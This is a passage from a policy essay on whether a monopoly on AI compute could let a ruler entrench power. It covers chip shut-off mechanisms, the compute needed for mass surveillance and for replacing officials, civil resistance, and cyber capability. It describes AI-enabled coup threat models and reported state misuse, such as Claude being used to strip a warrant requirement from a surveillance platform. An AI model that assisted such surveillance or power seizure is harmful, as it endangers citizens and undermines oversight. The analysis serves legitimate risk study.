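The Anthropic dispute is some evidence that subordinates can comply very quickly. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of the president's post, three days before the date on the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole rationale. But this order was easy to obey, since most employees lost only a piece of software. An order to cut off power to a rival's data centers, or to turn AI against fellow citizens, would be much harder to obey.

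### Controlling chips after their sale

A seller normally loses control of a chip on delivery. Features built into the chip could preserve that control, which would make a monopoly easier to enforce because the holder could let others use its hardware and still be able to cut them off.

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip must be no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Remote shut-off could work through a license. The chip would run at full speed only while it had a recent authorization signed by the controller, and would slow down or stop when that expired. The controller could therefore disable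 the chip without contacting it, by no longer sending renewals.

Before introducing hardware features, Belfield would introduce two simpler measures: a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, and random audits of who has each chip. The registry matters because a location check is useful only if someone notices which chips have stopped responding.

These features would not affect chips that lack them, but those chips would become a small share of the total if the market kept growing quickly. For example, if every new chip had a shut-off from tomorrow and installed computing power kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, chips without one would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. They would still amount to roughly 20 million H100e or more, and owners with time and physical access might find ways to disable the shut-offs on newer chips.

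Buyers would have good reason to refuse chips with a remote shut-off. The Pentagon justified its action against Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. That was wrong about Claude, but it would be true of these chips, and any foreign army would see the danger. The controller could insist on shut-offs only if buyers had no good alternative, so they are more useful for extending a near-monopoly than for creating one. A small group would want them because they would move the power to deny compute from thousands of people at hundreds of sites to whoever held the signing keys.

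### The case for and against an allied lead

Some people want democracies to deliberately concentrate AI compute. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and China's use of data centers abroad, because it thinks the Chinese government would use leading AI to automate repression. It also expects a close race to push developers into releasing models without proper safety measures. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from these controls, but researchers without that interest reach a similar view. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian regimes have historically needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and strong armies, which may become rivals for power. AI could reduce their dependence on both.

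The main objection to an allied lead is that later leaders would inherit the systems built to secure it. A single project would put the best chips, models and engineers under one command, and a later ruler who took it over would have no competing companies to overcome. Proponents of a democratic lead accept part of this objection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that AI will concentrate power in ways that could undermine democratic accountability, and Amodei called in January 2026 for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

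The objection is much stronger against a single project than against a lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose network of countries and say that democracies "do not need a monopoly on AI". If many companies compete and several governments hold chokepoints, a would-be ruler would still face all the obstacles described above. But a registry and a shut-off built to deny China chips would work equally well against a domestic rival, so even a policy aimed only at a lead could make a later monopoly easier.

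Belfield thinks a joint project would be less prone to misuse than one run by a single country or company. That depends on whether the partners could stop a member that turned on them. The Dutch, Taiwanese and Koreans could withhold new chipmaking machines and chips, but they couldn't switch off the data centers already running in the United States, which had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025. If the partners sent all new chips elsewhere and the world total tripled in a year, the American share would fall to a quarter. This is optimistic, because it assumes the partners could keep making good chips without American designers and had powered sites ready for them. Such sites take two to three years to build in most of the countries Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied, so allies who wanted this protection would need to start building before they had any reason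 to distrust their partner.

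## How much compute entrenched rule would need

A ruler who wanted to stay in power permanently could use AI for many tasks, from reading private messages to designing weapons. Some of these tasks take surprisingly little compute, and a monopoly on compute makes only some of the many tasks easier.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, covers most of the tasks. AI systems loyal to one person could replace officials and soldiers, and AI could handle surveillance, censorship and propaganda. A group with exclusive access to the best models could also outdo everyone else at weapons development, strategy and hacking.

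A ruler's need for compute is absolute if the task takes a fixed amount of work, such as reading every text message in a country. It is relative if the ruler must have more compute than an opponent, as when the ruler's hackers attack a network that the opponent is defending. If the opponent's compute doubled, the ruler would need no more chips to read the same messages, but might need many more to break into the same network.

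| Task | Kind of need |
|---|---|
| Reading communications | Absolute, unless people flood the network with decoy messages |
| Watching video | Absolute |
| Shaping public information | Absolute for censorship, relative for persuasion |
| Replacing officials | Absolute, but large |
| Running security forces | Absolute against unarmed civilians, relative against another army |
| Weapons and cyber operations | Relative |

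A monopoly helps most with tasks that depend on the ratio of the ruler's compute to an opponent's, because halving the opponent's compute improves that ratio as much as doubling the ruler's own. For tasks that need only a fixed amount of compute, a ruler who already has enough chips gains nothing by denying them to others.

### Reading everyone's messages

Suppose a government wants a model to read 20,000 tokens of text a day from each of 100 million people. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 15,000 words per person, more than most people write in a day.

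Suppose also that the model has 30 billion active parameters, the internal numbers it uses to process each token. This is close to the 32 billion of Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model from early 2026. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the day's work is:

100 million people × 20,000 tokens × 30 billion parameters × 2 = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40% of that speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and the government needs roughly 3,500 H100s, or about 0.2% of the compute OpenAI had in December 2025.

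Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides another way to check this figure. Epoch AI compared a model of how chips run Kimi with real tests and found that the chips reached about 65% of their maximum calculating speed, so 40% is cautious. The tests also cover writing text, which is slower per token because memory bandwidth limits it.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation after the H100) could handle about 6 million requests a second, each with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A government that read each person's messages once a day and wrote a 750-word report on everyone would make about 1,200 such requests a second. It would need 0.02% of those chips, equivalent to about 1,500 H100s. This is less than half the first estimate, mostly because newer chips can use less precise numbers.

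### The assumption that matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The audio and video figures use the illustrative assumption that the model turns each second of sound into 30 tokens and each second of video into 300.

| Case | H100s | Share of OpenAI's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3,500 | 0.2% |
| 1.4 billion people | 49,000 | 2.8% |
| 300 billion active parameters | 35,000 | 2.0% |
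| Adding an hour of audio per person per day | 22,000 | 1.3% |
| Adding an hour of video per person per day | 190,000 | 11% |
| Watching 50 million cameras all day | 2.25 million | 129% |

Watching the cameras would increase the compute needed by far the most, to about 650 times that of the original example. Even reading the messages of everyone on Earth would take only 80 times as much. The effects of the assumptions also multiply. If the model with 300 billion active parameters watched all 50 million cameras, it would need over 22 million H100s, which is more computing power than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could provide.

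A competent government would need less compute than this, because it would first use a small program to pick out the footage worth a closer look. The largest version of YOLOv8, a widely used program that recognizes objects in images, needs about 260 billion operations per image. Running it on one image per second from every camera would take roughly 32,000 H100s. Passing 1% of the footage to the language model would take another 22,000, for a total of about 3% of OpenAI's capacity. The government could also store the rest and search it later. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) points out that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language.

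All these figures should fall quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. If the number of chips needed fell at the slowest of those rates, the original example would take fewer than 400 H100s a year later.

The calculation assumes the government can obtain the messages in readable form. Encryption can prevent that, and getting around it requires access to people's phones or to the companies that run the services, which a government can't get just by having more AI chips.

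Reading every message also doesn't reliably identify opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a trade-off between accusing harmless people and missing dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of the 100 million people are organizing against the government, and that the model correctly classifies 99% of organizers and 99% of everyone else. It would find 9,900 organizers but also flag about a million other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be an organizer. A model ten times larger could reread the messages of everyone flagged using only about 350 more H100s. But if careful organizers write nothing suspicious, the larger model may not find them either.

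### What governments already do

Mali's government has a system much like the one in the example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects calls and text messages, recognizes people by voice when they switch SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. A language model can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from that feature.

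Claude did the engineering, but the finished platform uses only other models, running on local hardware. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not stop the platform. Under the worked example's assumptions, reading everything from 25 million SIM cards would take fewer than 900 H100s. A system that writes dossiers only on the phone numbers officials ask about should need far fewer.

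Anthropic found similar work in China and Iran. A single Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups was using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. In Iran, a unit linked to the security services used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. At 50 tokens per tweet, processing them all would take one H100 about twenty minutes.

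None of these surveillance operations used Anthropic's strongest models. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). He also said some of these users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

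Chinese police appear to have made the same choice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. In one report, the user claimed 300 people in their province worked on these operations. In another, the user said teams there had tried YOLOv8 and two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. In the cases described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, China-linked users typically asked ChatGPT to help design or promote monitoring tools, but not to do the monitoring.

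Anthropic and OpenAI can see only how their own models are used, so these reports probably miss most of what governments, including democratic ones, do with models on their own hardware. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses mainly on the United Kingdom, finds that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret.

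The reports also don't show that weak models would have been enough for every step. The consultant in Mali relied on Claude to write the software, and a monopolist could have refused access to Claude. But someone only has to build such a platform once, and ordinary programmers can also build it, though more slowly.

Censorship is like surveillance in that a model can check each post once, before anyone sees it. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that China's Communist Party already uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. Persuasion is harder because a ruler has to compete for people's attention.

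The ChatGPT user in OpenAI's report asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. Its YouTube videos got fewer than ten views each, and most of its posts on X got no response. The people running it had no trouble producing material, so more compute would probably not have helped. Across several operations, OpenAI found that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than whether AI had written the posts.

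### Replacing officials and security staff

Replacing a state's informants and officials with AI takes far more compute than reading citizens' messages. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, notes in his essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. He worries about an AI bureaucracy that would never leak information or disobey an illegal order.

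Barak's example is the IRS, the American tax agency. AI might already be able to do much of its work. The agency's leaders could then order large-scale investigations of their political enemies without needing AI as clever as a Nobel laureate. Even a well-behaved AI system might not object, because it would see one person's tax file without knowing why someone had chosen that person.

Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that enforcing a new Chinese law would take so much labor that only AI could realistically provide it. Among other things, the law forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity.

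The amount of compute needed depends on how many AI workers a chip can run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to process about 19 trillion tokens a day. It converts that total into workers by comparing it, in two ways, with the number of tokens a person's working day is worth.

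Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's chips could equal. The first was based on the speed of human thought. At about 380 words a minute for eight hours, a person gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, which would make the chips equal to 80 million workers. The second was based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that people had also done. It needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median of 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

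Other estimates are much lower. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. A chip running around the clock would do the work of six people with eight-hour days. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the whole world's compute could support only 6.8 million digital employees, or about 0.4 per H100e in operation. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides the available compute by a rough guess at the computing power of a human brain. That gives OpenAI about 100,000 workers, or 0.2 per H100.

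The next table uses these ratios to estimate the chips needed to replace 6 million people in a country of 100 million. For illustration, 5 million of them are officials and 1 million are informants, who make up the same share of the population as informants did in East Germany.

| Estimate | AI workers per H100e | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from tokens | 15 | 400,000 |
| caseymilkweed | 6 | 1 million |
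| *How Many Digital Employees* | 0.4 | 15 million |
| Comparison with the brain | 0.2 | 30 million |

Even the lowest figure is more than 100 times the compute the government needed to read everyone's messages. But it is only 2% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and less than half of what Chinese companies owned, so a ruler could have that much without being close to a monopoly. The highest figure is more than the whole world had. If that figure were right, a ruler might need almost every chip just to run the government. Taking chips from others would then help, even though the ruler needs a set amount of compute rather than more than others have. This situation would probably not last long, because the world's supply of compute is growing quickly.

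A ruler could also start by replacing only a few important agencies. By the same ratios, replacing an agency of 80,000 people, roughly the size of the IRS, would take about 5,000 to 400,000 H100s.

The estimates based on tokens or tasks count only work that AI can do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not actually have replaced 7 million employees, because people can do many things that the models cannot, however much compute they have. If an official's job were 90% paperwork that AI can handle and 10% meetings and inspections that it can't, the ruler would still need some officials.

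Security forces are even harder to replace with data centers. AI can choose whom to arrest, but a person or machine still has to make the arrest. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement because a regime's enforcers can still disobey. Armed drones could do part of this work, but Barak points out that their main advantage is resistance to jamming, which requires running the model on the drone itself. A drone army would therefore need a huge number of small chips but, once built, relatively little frontier compute.

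### Staying ahead of rivals

No fixed number of chips is enough for weapons and cyber operations, because opponents respond. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Publishing a new way to detect attackers' tools used to slow them down, but this group could adapt almost immediately. Defenders can also use AI to respond faster, and attackers then have to speed up again.

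This group did not use Anthropic's strongest models either, but it still attacked government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. A ruler doesn't need a monopoly to hack poorly defended opponents. Having much more compute would matter most against an opponent that also had good AI and used it well.

Over time, the compute a ruler needs to stay ahead of a rival grows, while the number of chips needed to read everyone's messages falls. Suppose the ruler needs twice as much compute as a rival that has a million H100e. The ruler needs 2 million this year, and 6 million next year if the rival's compute triples. A monopoly could stop this growth by preventing the rival from getting more chips, but it would barely affect the number of chips needed to read messages.

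Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading AI project might be able to run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if the software were as efficient as the brain. The project could then put far more labor into military research and hacking than the whole world does today. How much power this gave a ruler would depend on how many copies others could run, since a rival with half as many would also have an enormous workforce.

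This is why Forethought considers a coup much more likely if one project is far ahead of the others. It still sees a serious risk if several companies have similar models, because a head of state could fill the army and the civil service with loyal AI systems without having better AI than anyone else.

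## How much compute resistance would need

Opponents' need for compute varies as widely as the ruler's. Workers can hold a general strike without AI chips, but an army fighting the ruler's autonomous weapons might need a great many. A compute monopoly weakens opponents only where they depend on chips or the ruler no longer depends on people.

### Strikes, defections and mass refusal

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national government or win territorial independence. 325 of them relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as protests, strikes and refusal to cooperate. Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, 16% had limited success and 33%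 failed. Armed campaigns succeeded 26% of the time.

Chenoweth argues that large movements win by persuading the people a ruler depends on to stop helping. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners began to back the movement against apartheid after waves of strikes and boycotts. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that authoritarian governments almost always yielded when 3.5% of the population joined a campaign's peak event. That would be 3.5 million people in a country of 100 million. This pattern in past cases doesn't guarantee that a future movement of that size would succeed, partly because people are more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win.

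Recent movements have done worse. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010, according to Chenoweth's 2020 article. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers a narrower group of movements and probably uses a different definition of defeat.

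In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the decline mainly on changes in the movements. They had become smaller, relied too much on demonstrations, organized online where governments could watch them, and more often had violent fringes. By 2025 Chenoweth gave technology more of the blame. But the decline was already clear before ChatGPT existed, so a lead in frontier AI can't have caused it. If surveillance contributed, it did so using fairly ordinary technology.

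Other researchers dispute part of this record. The comparison of nonviolent and armed campaigns goes back to *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), which covered 1900 to 2006. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to its statistical models altered the findings. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for thinking nonviolence is much more effective than violence, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

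Whether peaceful movements often succeed matters more for judging a compute monopoly than whether they succeed more often than armed ones. Missing cases are therefore a bigger worry. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reproduced the book's results but discussed how researchers may have overlooked some campaigns. As a hypothetical example, if they had missed one failed nonviolent campaign for every four on record, the true success rate would be 41% instead of 51%. Even then, nonviolent campaigns would have often succeeded without any AI.

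But all of these campaigns faced rulers who needed people. Suppose a ruler has a million soldiers and police, and 20% refuse an order. The ruler loses 200,000 people, and others may follow. If machines had replaced all but 20,000 of them, the same share would be only 4,000 people. The ruler could also select, pay and watch those 20,000 much more carefully. Refusing would still take no compute, but it would harm the ruler far less. Replacing people with machines is the main way AI could defeat civil resistance, and by the lower estimates of the compute required, a ruler could do it without a monopoly.

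### What small local models can do

Some resistance benefits from AI without needing much of it. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarizes a Harvard workshop of activists, technologists and social scientists. The participants thought AI could help movements analyze large amounts of information, draft and summarize documents, and stay in touch with supporters. Some organizers already use it. In Venezuela in 2024, AI newscasters presented reports on the government's crackdown.

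*How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports an example from an earlier workshop. During Russia's 2018 elections, activists used AI to scan millions of hours of video from polling stations. The AI counted people entering, voting and leaving, and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes. The activists identified likely cases of ballot stuffing. The Russian government then stopped releasing election footage to the public, which required no compute.

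The assumptions behind the earlier surveillance calculation also give a rough estimate of how much compute opponents would need. Checking a million hours of video at one image per second with the largest version of YOLOv8 would take one H100 about four weeks. If 10,000 organizers each used a model with 30 billion active parameters to process a million tokens a day, they would need about 17 H100s in total. That number could be several times higher if the model generated a lot of text, but still tiny compared with the fleet of any large AI company.

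Many people could run a useful model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in real use may have been longer. A model that runs on a phone or laptop can keep working during an internet shutdown. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

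The largest open-weight models don't fit on a gaming card. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, while a server with eight H100s has 640. Ahmad Osman, who works on local AI, predicted in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) that by late 2027 a model running on a single gaming card would match GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. If Osman is right, a gaming card in late 2027 would run a model about as capable as a closed model from two years earlier.

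None of this shows that AI helps movements win. The two Harvard reports mostly record what participants thought, and Chenoweth and colleagues didn't plan to rigorously evaluate promising tools until late 2026. The participants agreed that AI can't replace personal relationships, and some worried that relying on it would weaken those relationships. Losing access to AI might therefore harm a movement less than losing its organizers.

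Small models can also help people check media for forgeries and defend their computers, but an adversary can adapt to defeat them. A translation model that works today will still translate in ten years, while a program that detects fake videos may fail as soon as someone builds a better video generator, and a security tool may miss a new kind of attack. For these tasks, opponents need models that keep up with the ruler's.

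### The gap between open and closed models

The best model that opponents can run themselves is usually an open-weight one. Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on December 3, 2026. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. One likely reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen.

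Open models are further behind the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open model on that test was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

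AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on simulated networks, including one where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these networks as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The longer lag may be due more to trouble with long tasks than to a lack of hacking skill. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model could attack a well-guarded target.

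Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones overall and still be unable to do the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the U.S. and UK institutes tested whether models could use 41 software flaws to run code of their choice on the target. The open model Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded 20 times on average.

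Running an open model for this kind of work is cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would rent one H100 for about a day. The ruler's advantage is in quantity as well as quality, because someone with a million chips could try thousands of approaches at once.

### How a monopoly could cut off new models

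Opponents can download these models for free only because developers with a lot of compute have trained them. In October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed the main open-weight developers as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A ruler who controlled all frontier compute could stop them all from training another competitive model.

People would keep the models they already had under the monopoly. AISI points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, others can copy them and run them privately, and nobody can withdraw them. Opponents would have a fixed stock of models, which would still be good enough for translation and documentation but would become less and less useful in a contest with the monopolist. If the closed frontier kept advancing and no new open model appeared, then after two years a lag of 93 days would have grown to more than two years and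 three months. Opponents could keep their models useful for longer by finding better ways to use them.

A monopoly has to be nearly complete to cut off opponents' supply of AI models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so one developer outside the ruler's control could supply every opponent in the world. Chinese companies already produce the leading open models with a small share of the world's AI compute.

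Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, report that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for users abroad. Foreign users often reach Chinese models through data centers full of American chips. At least 16 companies based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. A government that controlled those data centers could stop DeepSeek's model from running there, even if it couldn't delete the copies on people's own machines.

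Developers may also stop releasing models for their own reasons. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability. Governments can intervene too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

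Public institutions could replace some of this supply. A Swiss consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. But a monopolist who controlled new chips could block upgrades to such supercomputers, and the models trained on them would fall further behind.

### Comparing the two sides

The next table compares what each side needs. The numbers come from the worked examples, so they are only rough guides.

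| Task | Ruler's need | Opponents' need | Does the ratio matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes and mass refusal | 400,000 to 30 million H100e to replace 6 million staff | None | No |
| Private communication | About 3,500 H100s to read the messages of 100 million people, if it can obtain them | None, since encryption is ordinary software | No |
| Translation and documentation | None | About 17 H100s for 10,000 organizers, or their own computers | No |
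| Forged media | A good generator | A detector that keeps up, or sources that people trust | Partly |
| Computer security | A model that finds flaws before anyone fixes them | A model that finds the same flaws first | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Small chips in the weapons and frontier compute for design | Similar weapons or effective defenses | Yes, along with factories |
| AI research | More compute than any rival | A comparable amount | Yes |

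A domestic movement can win using only the methods in the first three rows of the table, as many have done. Having less compute than the ruler would matter mainly if the ruler used compute to replace the people whose refusal to cooperate gives the movement its power.

A foreign government trying to stop the ruler is more likely to face the tasks in the last three rows. It may have to protect its power grid from hackers, match the ruler's drones, or keep up in military research. It also has options that need little AI, such as refusing to sell the ruler chipmaking machines or deterring an invasion with nuclear weapons. But a large enough research lead might help the ruler get around both. A compute monopoly therefore threatens rival states more directly than it threatens a population on strike.

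Foreign governments may not be able to rescue a domestic movement either. Chenoweth argues in a 2020 article that mass participation and defections have historically mattered much more to movements than the behavior of foreign governments. A ruler who used AI to make defections harmless would remove a source of help more important than foreign governments.

### Whether attack or defense gains more

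Who benefits as both sides add AI depends partly on how good their models already are. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix it first with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent, attackers can expect 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws. The next table uses invented probabilities.

| Attackers find | Defenders fix first | Usable flaws |
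|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |

When both sides improve equally from a low level, attackers gain at first because they find many flaws that defenders still miss, but defenders gain later because few flaws remain. The last row shows the danger of a monopoly. Attackers have improved to 90% while defenders are stuck at 50% with an old model, so attackers have five times as many usable flaws as they would if both were at 90%.

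Real searches for software flaws are not independent, because two copies of the same model tend to find the same flaws. This helps defenders who can use the model before attackers do. But new software brings new flaws, so defenders never finish, and attackers may need only one flaw.

A fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned them into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This was easier than finding a flaw from scratch because the fix revealed where to look. But it shows that better defense can help attackers if updates are slow. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of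 five English-speaking countries, have also warned that AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

At present, opponents of a government don't have to find most software flaws themselves. Software companies can use the best closed models to fix their products, and dissidents get the same updates as everyone else. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A hostile monopolist could reverse this advantage by denying software companies the best models and keeping the flaws it found secret. Opponents would then lose protection that now requires no compute of their own.

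If attacking computers is easier than defending them, whichever side relies more on vulnerable ones suffers more, and that could be the ruler. Movements that organize online are exposed through their members' phones. But a ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have a huge amount of software to protect, and one serious flaw might disable many of those replacements at once. Exclusive access to the best models would help the ruler find such flaws first, but the ruler would still have to fix them on every machine.

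## How fast better algorithms and copied models erode a monopoly

A monopoly over chips can lose value even if no chips change hands. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, and a rival can copy a model that someone else paid to train. Both threaten the claim's second condition, that the monopoly lasts until the ruler is secure.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

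Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If a test score took 300 units of compute last year and takes 100 this year, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so a laboratory that also doubled its chips over that year would have six times as much effective compute as before.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure how fast algorithms improve, using existing models. One is to pick a capability level and track how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. The other is to fit an equation to many models' scores, training compute and release dates. Both methods are short of data, because companies often don't reveal how much compute they used, and a couple of unusual models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about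 a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244 million-fold in a year.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency tripled each year, and many later forecasts relied on that figure. Newer studies of existing models mostly suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the models with the best algorithms of their time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an AI safety organization, measured how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model fell. Two other studies instead trained small models with old and new methods: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

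| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Sensitive to small changes in the fit |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, for 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.65× |

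MIRI's figure of 60× is the most disputed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a commenter objected that it depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models looked very efficient by comparison. This is a good reason not to use 60× as a general rate of progress. But a monopolist with plenty of chips might also train wastefully, and a rival could then match its models with much less compute.

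The two experiments gave the lowest figures, partly because both teams worked with small models.

### Why large holders gain more

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gains from better algorithms one improvement at a time. They trained language models with fewer than 30 million parameters and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. The larger gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design used in today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one that took more compute.

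Extended to the training budgets of 2023, these trends account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data produced 88% of the doublings in that total. Both changes save more compute as budgets grow, so much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may have come from applying two old ones at larger scales.

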